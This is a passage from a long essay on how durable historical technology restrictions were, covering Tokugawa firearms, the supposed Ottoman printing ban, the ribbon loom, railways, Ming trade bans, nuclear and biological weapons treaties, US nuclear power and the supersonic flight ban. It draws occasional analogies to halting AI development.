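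Alexander Astroth, another historian whom lupusyonderboy quotes, disagrees, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns to keep them from the lords. The secret works at Sendai support this view, since a lord with no interest in guns would not have taken the risk. Farmers also bought guns illegally when they could not get licences. Without official intervention, Japan would probably have made and owned more guns, so this was a case of real, though partial, suppression.

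Peace and policy are hard to separate, because the shogunate's policies helped keep the peace. The shogunate held members of the lords' families hostage, limited the lords' fortifications and placed loyal lords near doubtful ones. Its control of gunmaking was another such measure. Peace then lowered the demand for guns, which presumably made this control easier to enforce.

From the 1630s the shogunate cut off nearly all foreign trade and contact. This isolation helped because the lords could not easily import weapons and no foreign army exposed how old Japan's guns had become. Isolation was possible only because nobody tried very hard to end it. One of Perrin's own explanations, as listed in the Nippon Foundation text, is that foreigners thought Japan too strong to invade. If so, Japan could neglect its guns partly because they had earned it a reputation for strength. As early as 1979, Watt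 doubted that events in a closed, feudal country during a long peace could show that technology can be controlled.

Licensing and the threat of punishment partly explain why villagers with guns at home did not use them in their disputes and revolts. Enomoto adds that lords and villagers had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. A lord who fired on his people risked losing their acceptance of his rule. Villagers in revolt usually wanted limited concessions, such as lower dues, and seldom meant to overthrow anyone. Historians have inferred this understanding from how both groups behaved, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that villagers had guns. But fear of punishment alone would not explain why the lords also held back.

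### Could Perrin be right about the outcome?

lupusyonderboy, who admits to being an "extreme non-expert", argues that the critics move too quickly. Perrin may have been wrong about why the Japanese put guns aside, but it does not follow that they kept using them. If the nuclear powers scrapped their arsenals because the weapons had come to seem irrelevant, nobody would complain about the reason. The blogger also cites John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima in 1855. Rodgers found that the islanders, whose home had given the gun its Japanese name, "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms".

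The reply is right about warfare. A country that had sent tens of thousands of gunners into battle went more than two centuries with almost no gun battles, which is remarkable whatever the cause. But Perrin also wrote that Japan became almost entirely free of guns and went back to an older weapon. The village registers refute the first claim. Nor did the Japanese go back to fighting wars with swords, since they had no wars. Rodgers's impression comes from a short visit to one island. When a new government took power in 1868, it found thousands of old matchlocks in storage.

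The Nippon Foundation text says specialists dismissed Perrin over a few minor errors of fact. But whether the villages had guns is an important question in a book about giving them up. Perrin was, however, more careful about the nuclear comparison than many of his readers. In a passage that the magazine Rain quotes, he called Japan "no exact analogy" to the problem of nuclear weapons.

The distinction matters for any halt modeled on Japan. If the shoguns removed a weapon and peace followed, other rulers might copy the method. But if peace came first and the weapon then lost most of its military purpose, other rulers would have to create peace first, which is much harder.

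### Foreign ships and rearmament

The restraint was weakening before foreigners arrived in force. In the early nineteenth century, more people lost their land, and some joined armed gangs and carried illegal guns. The shogunate repeatedly issued edicts against the gangs and searched villages for unregistered weapons.

Four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853, and Japan began opening its ports the next year. According to the University of Tokyo historian Hoya, the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 guns of a modern Dutch type. Hoya reports that its contractors made 8,000 in 1861, more than the eighteenth-century standing orders would have produced in fifty years, and that Satsuma, a powerful southern domain, bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868.

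Japan could rearm quickly because it still had gunsmiths, gunnery teachers and men who knew how to shoot. But the long pause had left it far behind. At a contest in Satsuma in 1865, matchlock experts usually missed a metal target 200 yards away, and their few hits left only faint marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear of the barrel, then drove every bullet halfway through the metal. Japanese workshops could not make breech-loaders, so the domains had to import them.

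Foreign danger thus pushed the shogunate into adopting what it had held back, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict. The shogunate also had good reason to fear the result. Short of money, it urged the lords, whom it had kept weak for two centuries, to make their own guns. Satsuma and Choshu, another southern domain, then used modern rifles to overthrow it in the civil war of 1868–69. In 1873 the new government introduced universal conscription, which gave commoners guns and ended the samurai's special position as warriors, as the samurai of 1603 may have feared.

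### Japan under the four tests

The shogunate stopped people from making guns without approval, owning them without a licence and using them against one another, but possession, hunting and military drill continued. Warriors and many thousands of villagers kept access to guns, so this was far from a full halt. It was also not a clear case of rulers reserving guns for their own use, since in some domains commoners had more guns than the rulers' own men.

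The restraint on gun warfare lasted about 225 years, from 1638 until the 1860s, and outlived a long series of shoguns, so it easily meets the definition of durable. But all of those shoguns came from the same family, so the arrangement never faced a hostile takeover until the one that ended it. A foreign threat, and then domestic rivals who had armed themselves to meet that threat, brought it to an end.

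Japan is therefore good evidence that a government can leave a dangerous tool in wide use and still make one use of it rare for a very long time. The equivalent for AI would be a country where people used licensed models every day but almost never for a few forbidden purposes. The comparison is imperfect because neighbours would hear a gunshot but might not notice someone misusing a model on a private computer.

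The case is weak evidence that rulers will renounce a technology they need. The Tokugawa had no foreign enemy to fight for two centuries, and two years after such an enemy appeared, they were planning to mass-produce guns. The governments that might halt AI already have rivals that have AI.

Japan did later take most guns from its people, but under foreign occupation. In 1945 the Allied forces ordered the government to collect civilians' weapons, and Enomoto describes police searching house by house while American troops patrolled in cars. By March 1946 they had taken about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting rifles and 898,000 swords. An ordinance that year banned civilian guns in principle but allowed licences for hunting, and Japan has kept the general ban since it regained independence in 1952. Enomoto notes that force alone cannot account for the ban's continuing public support, and that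 historians have yet to explain it.

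## How long did bans on printing, looms and railways last?

The stories of rulers banning printing, looms and railways each have some truth in them, but the restrictions were narrower than the usual accounts suggest, and the most famous of the bans may never have existed. Writers on technology often say that Ottoman sultans outlawed printing, that German authorities outlawed a loom, and that the emperors of Russia and Austria kept out railways. Rulers had a less obvious reason to block these technologies, which mostly make a country richer, than the shoguns had to watch gunmakers, whose products could be used to kill them.

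### Did the sultans ban printing?

In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing on pain of death in 1483 or 1485, a few decades after Johannes Gutenberg introduced movable type in Europe. His son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it held until 1727, when Ahmed III let İbrahim Müteferrika open a press in Istanbul. A ban of more than 240 years would be one of the longest halts on record.

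Nobody has found either edict. The historian Kathryn Schwartz described her search for them in a 2017 article, and Blair (2023), her former teacher, retraces it. The earliest mention Schwartz found was in a French book of 1584 by the priest André Thevet, who gave no source. Thevet had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic, and he was once sued for publishing another man's work without credit. Schwartz found only two decrees on printing by sultans from the whole period, and neither was a ban. In the first, from 1588, Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The second was Ahmed's permission of 1727. Schwartz traces the story of the ban to European scholars and "their sense of Ottoman inadequacy", in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023).

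*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) cites a Turkish scholar who pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. The absence of an edict from 1483 is therefore not evidence that Bayezid never issued one.

People's actions at the time are better evidence. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, notes that Bayezid received a printed geography book from Florence as a gift in 1483, the year of the supposed ban. Ten years later, Jewish refugees from Spain set up a press in his capital, and Jewish presses were operating in Istanbul and Salonica in 1515. Count Luigi Marsigli, who fought the Ottomans, lived among them as a prisoner and spoke their language, wrote that the Turks avoided printing to protect the livelihoods of Istanbul's copyists, whom he numbered at 90,000, and not because it was prohibited.

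### Who printed, and in which letters

Other communities printed throughout. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) describes the Jewish press of 1493, an Armenian press of 1567 and a Greek one of 1627. These presses apparently needed no licence, since none survives. The authorities stepped in mainly when one group of Christians complained about another. Janissaries wrecked the Greek press in January 1628 after Jesuit missionaries and the French embassy persuaded the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press that was printing Catholic material and left the other Armenian presses alone.

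Printing in Arabic letters, which Muslims used for both Arabic and Turkish, was probably restricted. A French naturalist who visited Istanbul in the 1540s reported that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type, and a Czech traveller later said the same. The best witness is Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who, unlike the travellers, had a practical reason to find out. In 1634 he planned to print a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, and he decided to set the Arabic part in Hebrew letters since nobody there printed in Arabic type, "because the Turks do not want it".

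If these reports are right, the restriction lasted at least from the 1540s to the 1630s. It had lapsed or acquired exceptions by 1706, when a Christian press in Aleppo began printing religious books in Arabic. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) also describes poll-tax receipts from the 1690s, printed in Arabic script from carved blocks. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them.

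In *Printing banned by Islam?*, a blog post that translates several of the documents, Pearse (2009) concludes that there was plainly a ban in practice, because no Muslim press opened before 1727 even though foreigners kept proposing one. Pearse considers the exact form of the prohibition a technical detail. But Pearse infers a ban from the absence of presses, and Muslims may have had other reasons not to print.

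### Legitimacy or a lack of readers?

Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful but think that some severe restriction existed. They point to the 1727 decree, in which Ahmed promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. The phrase suggests that something had been hidden, but it also suited Müteferrika, who, as Schwartz noted, printed the decree in his first book to promote his press.

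One explanation for the Ottoman restrictions on printing starts with how the sultan collected taxes. People paid more willingly if they thought he had a right to rule, and religious scholars were the main people who told them so. The scholars' authority depended on teaching, largely by word of mouth, and cheap books would have weakened it by letting people learn without them. Gunpowder strengthened the soldiers who also kept the sultan in power, and the Ottomans adopted it quickly.

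In the model, the possible uses of a technology run from θ = 1, no use at all, to θ*, the use that raises output most. Output is proportional to θ. The share of it that the ruler can collect is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology weakens the people who vouch for him. His revenue is therefore proportional to

θ · e^(γθ),

which, when γ is negative, is highest at θ = −1/γ.

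Suppose that unrestricted printing would double output, so that θ* = 2, and that the ruler's revenue without printing is 100.

| Damage to legitimacy (γ) | Revenue if he allows every use | Best he can do | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 134 | 134 | allows every use |
| −0.7 | 99 | 106, at θ = 1.43 | allows some uses |
| −1.2 | 60 | 100, at θ = 1 | suppresses it |

The Ottoman case looks most like the middle row. Coşgel and colleagues add that a ruler has to pay for monitoring, and that monitoring a ban on a typeface costs less than monitoring a ban on particular titles. An inspector can recognise Arabic letters at a glance, but he would have to read what the printers produced to enforce a list of forbidden books. In their account, provincial notables had become another source of support by the eighteenth century, so the sultan could risk offending the scholars a little.

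The scholars' own actions count against the theory. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that the empire's highest religious authority approved Müteferrika's press and that three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge oversaw its proofreading. After Müteferrika died in 1747, most of the people who revived the press at various times were also senior scholars. The decree of 1588 counts against the theory too, because it protected men who imported printed Arabic books, and a sultan who feared those books would have had little reason to do that.

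The other explanation is that few people wanted printed books. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome printed Arabic editions of works by Muslim scholars on medicine, geometry and geography, partly for the Ottoman market. Sabev reports that 3,906 copies of the three books were still unsold in a Florentine palace in the eighteenth century. In the 1670s a French scholar in Istanbul saw a bookseller fail to sell the medical volume, although manuscripts of it cost far more. Müteferrika's press issued only sixteen publications, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking provinces to the nineteenth century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, many more presses should have opened once Ahmed gave his permission.

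However, the permission left out the books most likely to sell. It covered dictionaries, histories and works on science, but excluded religious law, theology, commentaries on the Qur'an and the traditions of the Prophet. Leber notes that the empire's Jews, Armenians and Greeks mainly wanted religious and liturgical books from their printers. We can therefore infer little from weak sales of geography books about how a well-printed Qur'an would have sold. The decree presents the exclusion as part of Müteferrika's own request, so it is unclear whose idea it was.

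The ban on printed Qur'ans is much better documented than the one attributed to Bayezid. By 1825 the Ottoman government had prohibited the sale of Qur'ans printed in Russia and sent them back. An official document of 1872 still described printing the Qur'an or trading in printed copies as forbidden, although unlicensed copies seem to have circulated. The state authorised its first printed edition in 1874, using lithography, which reproduces handwriting. The ban lasted about fifty years counting from 1825, or 147 if it began in 1727. It was durable on either count and outlasted several sultans, but it covered only one book, while the empire printed many others.

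### A loom that wove several ribbons at once

The ribbon loom, also called the engine loom, let one person weave several ribbons at once instead of one at a time. It alarmed weavers' guilds across Europe in the seventeenth century. Pfister (2009), in *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, uses the loom's spread to study how guilds responded to new technology.

Many later writers know the bans from Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867), which drew on older histories of inventions. In Marx's account, riots by ribbon weavers forced the town council of Leiden, in the Netherlands, to prohibit the loom. Cologne banned it in 1676, and in 1685 the emperor forbade it throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German states. Hamburg's senate had a loom burnt in public. A later emperor, Charles VI, renewed the imperial ban in 1719. Saxony did not openly permit the loom until 1765, so on paper the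 prohibition lasted up to eighty years.

It is much less certain that the loom disappeared. Charles would hardly have needed to repeat the edict after 34 years if people had been obeying it, and Marx's word "openly" suggests that Saxons had been using the loom before 1765. Emperors also had few means of enforcing their edicts. When Charles issued a general ordinance on the guilds in 1731, the regional bodies responsible for it had no way to enforce it, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Trade Ordinance*. They had to leave enforcement to the separate German states, which moved cautiously.

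Anyone who wanted ribbons from the new loom could also buy them from abroad. Refugees from France and the Netherlands had founded a ribbon trade in Basel, a Swiss city just outside the Empire. Around 1670 Basel's weavers reconstructed a loom from Haarlem, and Historisches Museum Basel credits the loom with giving them an edge over their French competitors. Cottagers in the countryside worked these looms, which made the work harder for an urban guild to supervise. The emperor's ban of 1685 came about fifteen years after a neighbour had built an export industry on the machine.

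The guilds complained, but the authorities seem to have cared at least as much about public order. Charles's ordinance of 1731 threatened disobedient guilds with dissolution and made strikes and uprisings punishable by death. Given this attitude to craftsmen, Charles probably banned their competitor's loom to prevent unrest, as Frey's account of rulers and displaced workers would predict.

Marx also repeated a story that the authorities in Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The story comes from an Italian abbot writing far away and some decades later, so it is best treated as a legend. The same is true of the Roman story that the emperor Tiberius had a craftsman killed for showing him flexible glass, in case it made gold worthless. Pliny the Elder recorded a milder version, in which only the workshop was destroyed, and warned that people repeated the story more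 often than they could vouch for it.

### Railways and the fear of revolution

The first public railway to use steam locomotives opened in England in 1825. By 1850 the great powers had built very different amounts of track, according to figures Acemoglu and Robinson take from a standard statistical handbook.

| | Railway in 1850 (km) | Compared with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14,518 | 29 times |
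| Britain | 9,797 | 20 times |
| Germany | 5,856 | 12 times |
| Habsburg Empire (Austria) | 1,357 | 2.7 times |
| Russia | 501 | |

The governments of Austria and Russia left unusually frank records of their fear that industry would cause unrest. In the 1790s, during the French Revolution, senior Austrian officials argued that large factories would create a class of wage workers who would spread revolutionary ideas. Emperor Francis I agreed, and he later rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, Nicholas I took the throne in 1825 during an attempted coup. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, opposed railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Acemoglu and Robinson cite these statements as evidence that rulers blocked industry to protect their power.

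The statements are good evidence of motive, but the railway bans were short or incomplete. Francis could hardly have blocked steam railways before 1825, and he died in 1835, so his refusal lasted ten years at most. His successor's government licensed a steam railway in 1836. Even under Francis, a company built a long horse-drawn railway from Budweis to Linz. Nearly all of Austria's steam track in the table must date from the fifteen years after his death.

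Nicholas is an even worse example. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line in his reign, but it built at least two. A short line from St Petersburg to the palace at Tsarskoe Selo opened in 1837. In 1842 Nicholas ordered a line of about 650 kilometres from St Petersburg to Moscow, although most of his ministers objected. It was finished in 1851, just too late to count fully in the table, and roughly doubled the Russian total. Kankrin wanted to keep railways out, but Nicholas overruled him.

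Austrian hostility to factories is a stronger example of durable suppression. It lasted from the 1790s to the revolution of 1848, through a change of emperor. But it consisted of refusals and discouragement, and factories still appeared, so industry grew slowly instead of stopping.

Both governments changed course after a shock. Austria had held back factories and railways for half a century for fear that they would bring revolution, but revolution reached Vienna anyway in 1848. The government then freed the peasants from feudal obligations and began to promote industry. Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853–56 to enemies with better technology, and the next tsar, Alexander II, started building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The old fears had some basis, however, because industrial growth gave Russia a new urban working class, whose strikes in 1902–03 helped lead to the revolution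 of 1905.

Some economic historians doubt that political blocking explains the lag. If it did, Austrian growth should have jumped when the blocking stopped. David Good, in *The Economic Rise of the Habsburg Empire* (1984), and John Komlos, in *The Habsburg Monarchy as a Customs Union* (1983), argued that growth was gradual, had begun well before the 1848 revolution and did not jump after it. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, saying that both empires industrialised rapidly once the political barriers weakened. But they acknowledge that feudal labour and poor schooling made industry less rewarding there, which would have slowed it under any government.

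Prussia's government was also suspicious of railways at first, yet by 1850 Germany had twelve times as much track as Russia. Official suspicion alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Russia was also poorer and had much longer distances to cover, and private investors had less to gain there. Nobody has separated these causes well, so I can't say how much each contributed.

### Did rival states make bans fail?

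Eric Jones (*The European Miracle*, 1981) and Joel Mokyr (*The Lever of Riches*, 1990) argued that Europe's political division made suppression hard to sustain. Inventors rejected by one ruler could go to another. Goods made with banned machines came in from abroad, and rulers who fell too far behind in technology lost wars.

Skilled refugees took printing to Istanbul and ribbon weaving to Basel. The monk Makarije, who ran a press in Montenegro, fled an Ottoman invasion in 1496 and was printing again in Wallachia, in present-day Romania, by 1508. Political division may also have helped Germany's railways, since the first German steam line opened in 1835 in Bavaria, where Prussian officials had no say. Where power was divided in this way, guilds seldom held back a technology for long. Coşgel and colleagues report that the scribes of Paris delayed printing there by only twenty years. Transformer's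 *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes a Venetian monk and scribe who begged the doge in the 1470s to act against the printers, without success, and concludes that workers have very rarely blocked a technology in the long run.

The pressure from war is more selective than the argument implies. It ended Russia's caution about railways, which move troops, and Japan's neglect of guns. The Ottomans fought European powers for centuries and copied their cannon, but felt no comparable need to copy their printing presses, because a lack of artillery could lose them a province and a lack of printed books had no such visible effect.

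From 1686 to 1759, the French crown banned both importing printed cotton from India and printing cotton at home. According to Crosby (2015), no other European country kept such a ban for nearly as long. The usual explanation is that the crown was protecting older textile manufacturers, though Crosby doubts that this was its consistent aim. The ban lasted 73 years even though France was surrounded by rivals and fought several of them. Printed cotton did not help win battles, so those wars gave the king no reason to allow it.

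Because AI has obvious military uses, a government that gave it up alone would face the kind of pressure Russia faced after the Crimean War, and could not expect to be left alone for as long as France was over cotton. Rivalry might instead help sustain a halt if all the rivals agreed to stop together, but none of the governments in these cases tried that.

### Did large empires do better?

If division weakens bans, a single large state should be able to hold them longer. Ming China is the standard example. Between 1405 and 1433 the court sent enormous fleets under the admiral Zheng He as far as East Africa, then stopped. It also banned private overseas trade for almost 200 years, from 1371 to 1567.

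The great voyages ended easily because only the court had the ships and money to continue them, and no rival at sea gave it a reason to start again. The officials who opposed the voyages also had ordinary objections, above all the cost and the more urgent danger on the northern frontier. It is therefore hard to tell how far China suppressed long-distance voyages and how far it just stopped funding them.

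Private trade was harder to stop. Merchants on the south-east coast could build or buy their own ships, and the emperor, though he ruled the whole coast, could not watch all of it. Smuggling grew until it became a serious military problem in the sixteenth century. In 1567 the government gave up and licensed private voyages from a port in Fujian.

| Ban | Dates | Length | What people did meanwhile |
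|---|---|---|---|
| Private overseas trade, Ming China | 1371–1567 | 196 years | smuggled on a large scale |
| Printed Qur'ans, Ottoman Empire | by 1825, perhaps 1727, to 1874 | 50 to 147 years | used manuscripts and some unlicensed copies |
| Ribbon loom, Holy Roman Empire | 1685–1765 | up to 80 years | probably used it in places |
| Printed cotton, France | 1686–1759 | 73 years | neighbouring countries allowed it sooner |

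A unified empire imposed the longest ban, which fits the argument of Jones and Mokyr. But four cases are a poor sample, especially when historians remember them partly because they lasted so long. The Chinese ban was also widely evaded, and it lasted more because the court was stubborn than because the court could enforce it.

Later Chinese history also suggests that a large state can resist outside pressure for longer. China lost the Opium War to Britain in 1842, but research that Acemoglu and Robinson cite found that the old regime kept obstructing foreign technology until 1895 by confining foreign businesses to certain ports and keeping them out of mining and railway construction. Japan, which was smaller and more exposed, changed its policy within a few years of seeing American warships. China's rulers could lose more territory before they had to change, and they accepted such losses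 for half a century.

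## Which halts by treaty or regulation have lasted?

Since 1945 governments have had treaties, licensing agencies and trained inspectors to help them restrain technology, and they have held back more often than most people remember. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like the internet. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. Elsewhere Maas lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more study.

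### What counts as restraint?

Maas thinks lists of successful restraint are probably too short, because people easily overlook weapons that were never built, and abandoned ones look unworkable in hindsight, while failures of arms control are easy to remember. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from the interests of the states involved.

The list may also be too long. It includes a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers kept guns throughout. It also includes the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, although it was missing for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone suppressed it. Other entries, such as France's hovertrains, might have failed without any opposition. A government that cancels an expensive project has a motive to call the decision prudent, and a historian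 who believes that explanation will count a commercial failure as restraint. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that officials sometimes stopped because they thought a technology would not work or would cost too much.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes most of the failures, but also the rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, who block a technology to protect themselves. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the project's case studies, which cover geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

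Neither list can give a success rate, because both leave out failed attempts at restraint. Individual cases are more informative, since they show who kept access to the technology and why the halt lasted.

### Nuclear weapons

The first American proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was close to a full halt. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports several explanations for the plan's failure, including early Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

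Governments later settled for limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. In its early years it had no effective verification, and France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out. Bunk, a website on American history, calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier".

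Even so, nuclear weapons spread much less than people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) traces how far each country went toward getting them.

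| Stage reached | Countries |
|---|---|
| Explored a weapons programme | 31 |
| Launched one | 17 |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 |
| Have them in 2026 | 9 |

Maas's finding that states abandoned most nuclear weapons programmes holds only if exploring the idea counts as having a programme. Of the 17 countries that launched one, 10 got the bomb. Restraint worked mostly on countries that had only explored the idea, which make up 14 of the 21 that never got the bomb. South Africa is the only country that built its own weapons and then dismantled them.

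Scarce materials probably helped most. A bomb needs plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is of the type a bomb requires, and separating it takes a large plant and years of work. According to Wellerstein, officials on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, also tried to control the ore by securing the rights to every significant known deposit. Uranium was too common for that to work for long, but enrichment plants and reactors stayed scarce and were hard to hide.

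Countries that could not build these facilities needed foreign suppliers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers would have spread the bomb further if the United States and the Soviet Union had not blocked it, and warns that they may be losing the ability to do so. Many countries also had a substitute for their own bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, so the United States could threaten to withdraw it when South Korea began work on a weapon in the 1970s.

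The system had serious failures. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament, but they still have their weapons. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects the number to start rising again. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

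The treaty is durable: it has been in force for 56 years and has outlasted all the leaders who concluded it. But it is an example of reserved use, and it offers little evidence that a state will give up a weapon it relies on.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are fully banned on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons for every member. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks.

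The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The ban also depends on purpose, since members may keep dangerous germs to develop vaccines and other defences. A laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one growing it for a bomb, so even an inspector might not be sure which the laboratory was doing.

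The Soviet government helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then enlarged its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. From about 1973 it used Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines, as cover for work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

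For almost twenty years, the leaders of one of the two strongest military powers secretly kept a technology that the world thought they had given up. From outside, their reserved use looked like a full halt. Members of the convention negotiated over a system of inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

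Most other governments seem not to have pursued biological weapons, mainly because they had little use for them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. A state with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to threaten its enemies, which made it easier for the United States to renounce biological weapons in 1969. Public disgust also helps, and no government today admits to having a biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for over fifty years, but without inspections nobody can say how well its members comply. It probably works best on governments that already had little interest in these weapons.

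### Nuclear power in the United States

Construction of new nuclear power stations nearly stopped in the United States without a national ban. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, only 4 in 1975, and none for about three decades after 1978. They cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. Regulators approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012. The first reactors they approved after that began commercial operation in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

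Safety rules raised the cost of reactors both directly and through delays. Regulators required more equipment and checks, and they often changed the requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The resulting delays were expensive because a utility borrows heavily to build a reactor and earns nothing from it until it starts up. A utility that borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest and then waited five extra years would owe about $3.2 billion, even if it added nothing to the plant.

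Growth in American electricity use also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, from about 7% a year, a rate that doubles use in a decade. Utilities that still needed new plants could burn coal. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, turned more people against nuclear power and led to stricter rules, but it cannot have caused the collapse in orders four years earlier.

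France's state-owned utility built dozens of reactors of a few standard designs from the 1970s onwards, and they came to supply about three-quarters of the country's electricity. This suggests that the technology itself was not what held back nuclear power in the United States. But France had little coal or oil of its own and a government that wanted reactors, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to American rules.

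Nuclear power regulation is a borderline case of suppression, because most regulators wanted to make reactors safe rather than end the industry. Some opponents did want to end it, and used hearings and lawsuits to delay construction. California went further in 1976, when it barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste.

The halt applied only to new projects. Utilities kept running their reactors and finished many they had already begun, and American reactors produced three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1980. The equivalent for AI would be a halt like the one Barnett describes, on training new models but not on using existing ones.

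The pause in approvals lasted 34 years, under six presidents. During that time suppliers left the business and experienced engineers retired, which made new construction harder and probably contributed to the delays in Georgia. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That will make approval faster, but utilities will still have to find workers and suppliers who have built a reactor before.

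### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Aircraft flying that fast produce shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to public anger over tests in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms in about six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

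The FAA banned supersonic speed to prevent sonic booms, because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and regulators could not reliably monitor or control booms with the technology of the time. Speed is easy to check, as Arabic type would have been for an Ottoman inspector. But the ban also covered any future supersonic aircraft whose boom never reached the ground.

The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was easy to keep because few airlines wanted to break it. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. The British-French Concorde used a great deal of fuel per passenger, and only 14 entered airline service. Ordinary jets took a few hours longer but were much cheaper to fly on. The ban partly caused this weak demand, though, since it closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. It was also simple to enforce, because thousands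 of people would hear a violation.

Even here the government kept a technology that it denied to others. The rule never applied to military aircraft, which still fly supersonically over parts of the country.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later the FAA proposed to replace the speed limit with a noise limit, which would cap the pressure of a boom at ground level at 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about eighteen times as strong. An aircraft can meet the limit if it flies at the right height and speed, because the atmosphere then bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

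The House of Representatives passed a bill to the same effect in March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, who sponsored it. Public comments on the FAA's proposal closed on August 17, and the rule was still pending later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so the original ban has lasted more than fifty years. It has weakened because engineers found a way to avoid the harm that justified it, and because the government came to see it as a handicap in an industry it wants American companies to lead.

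### Inspectors at missile bases

Although the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme, it and the United States began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988 under a treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States and Russia continued the inspections under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, which took effect in 2011. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each to carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

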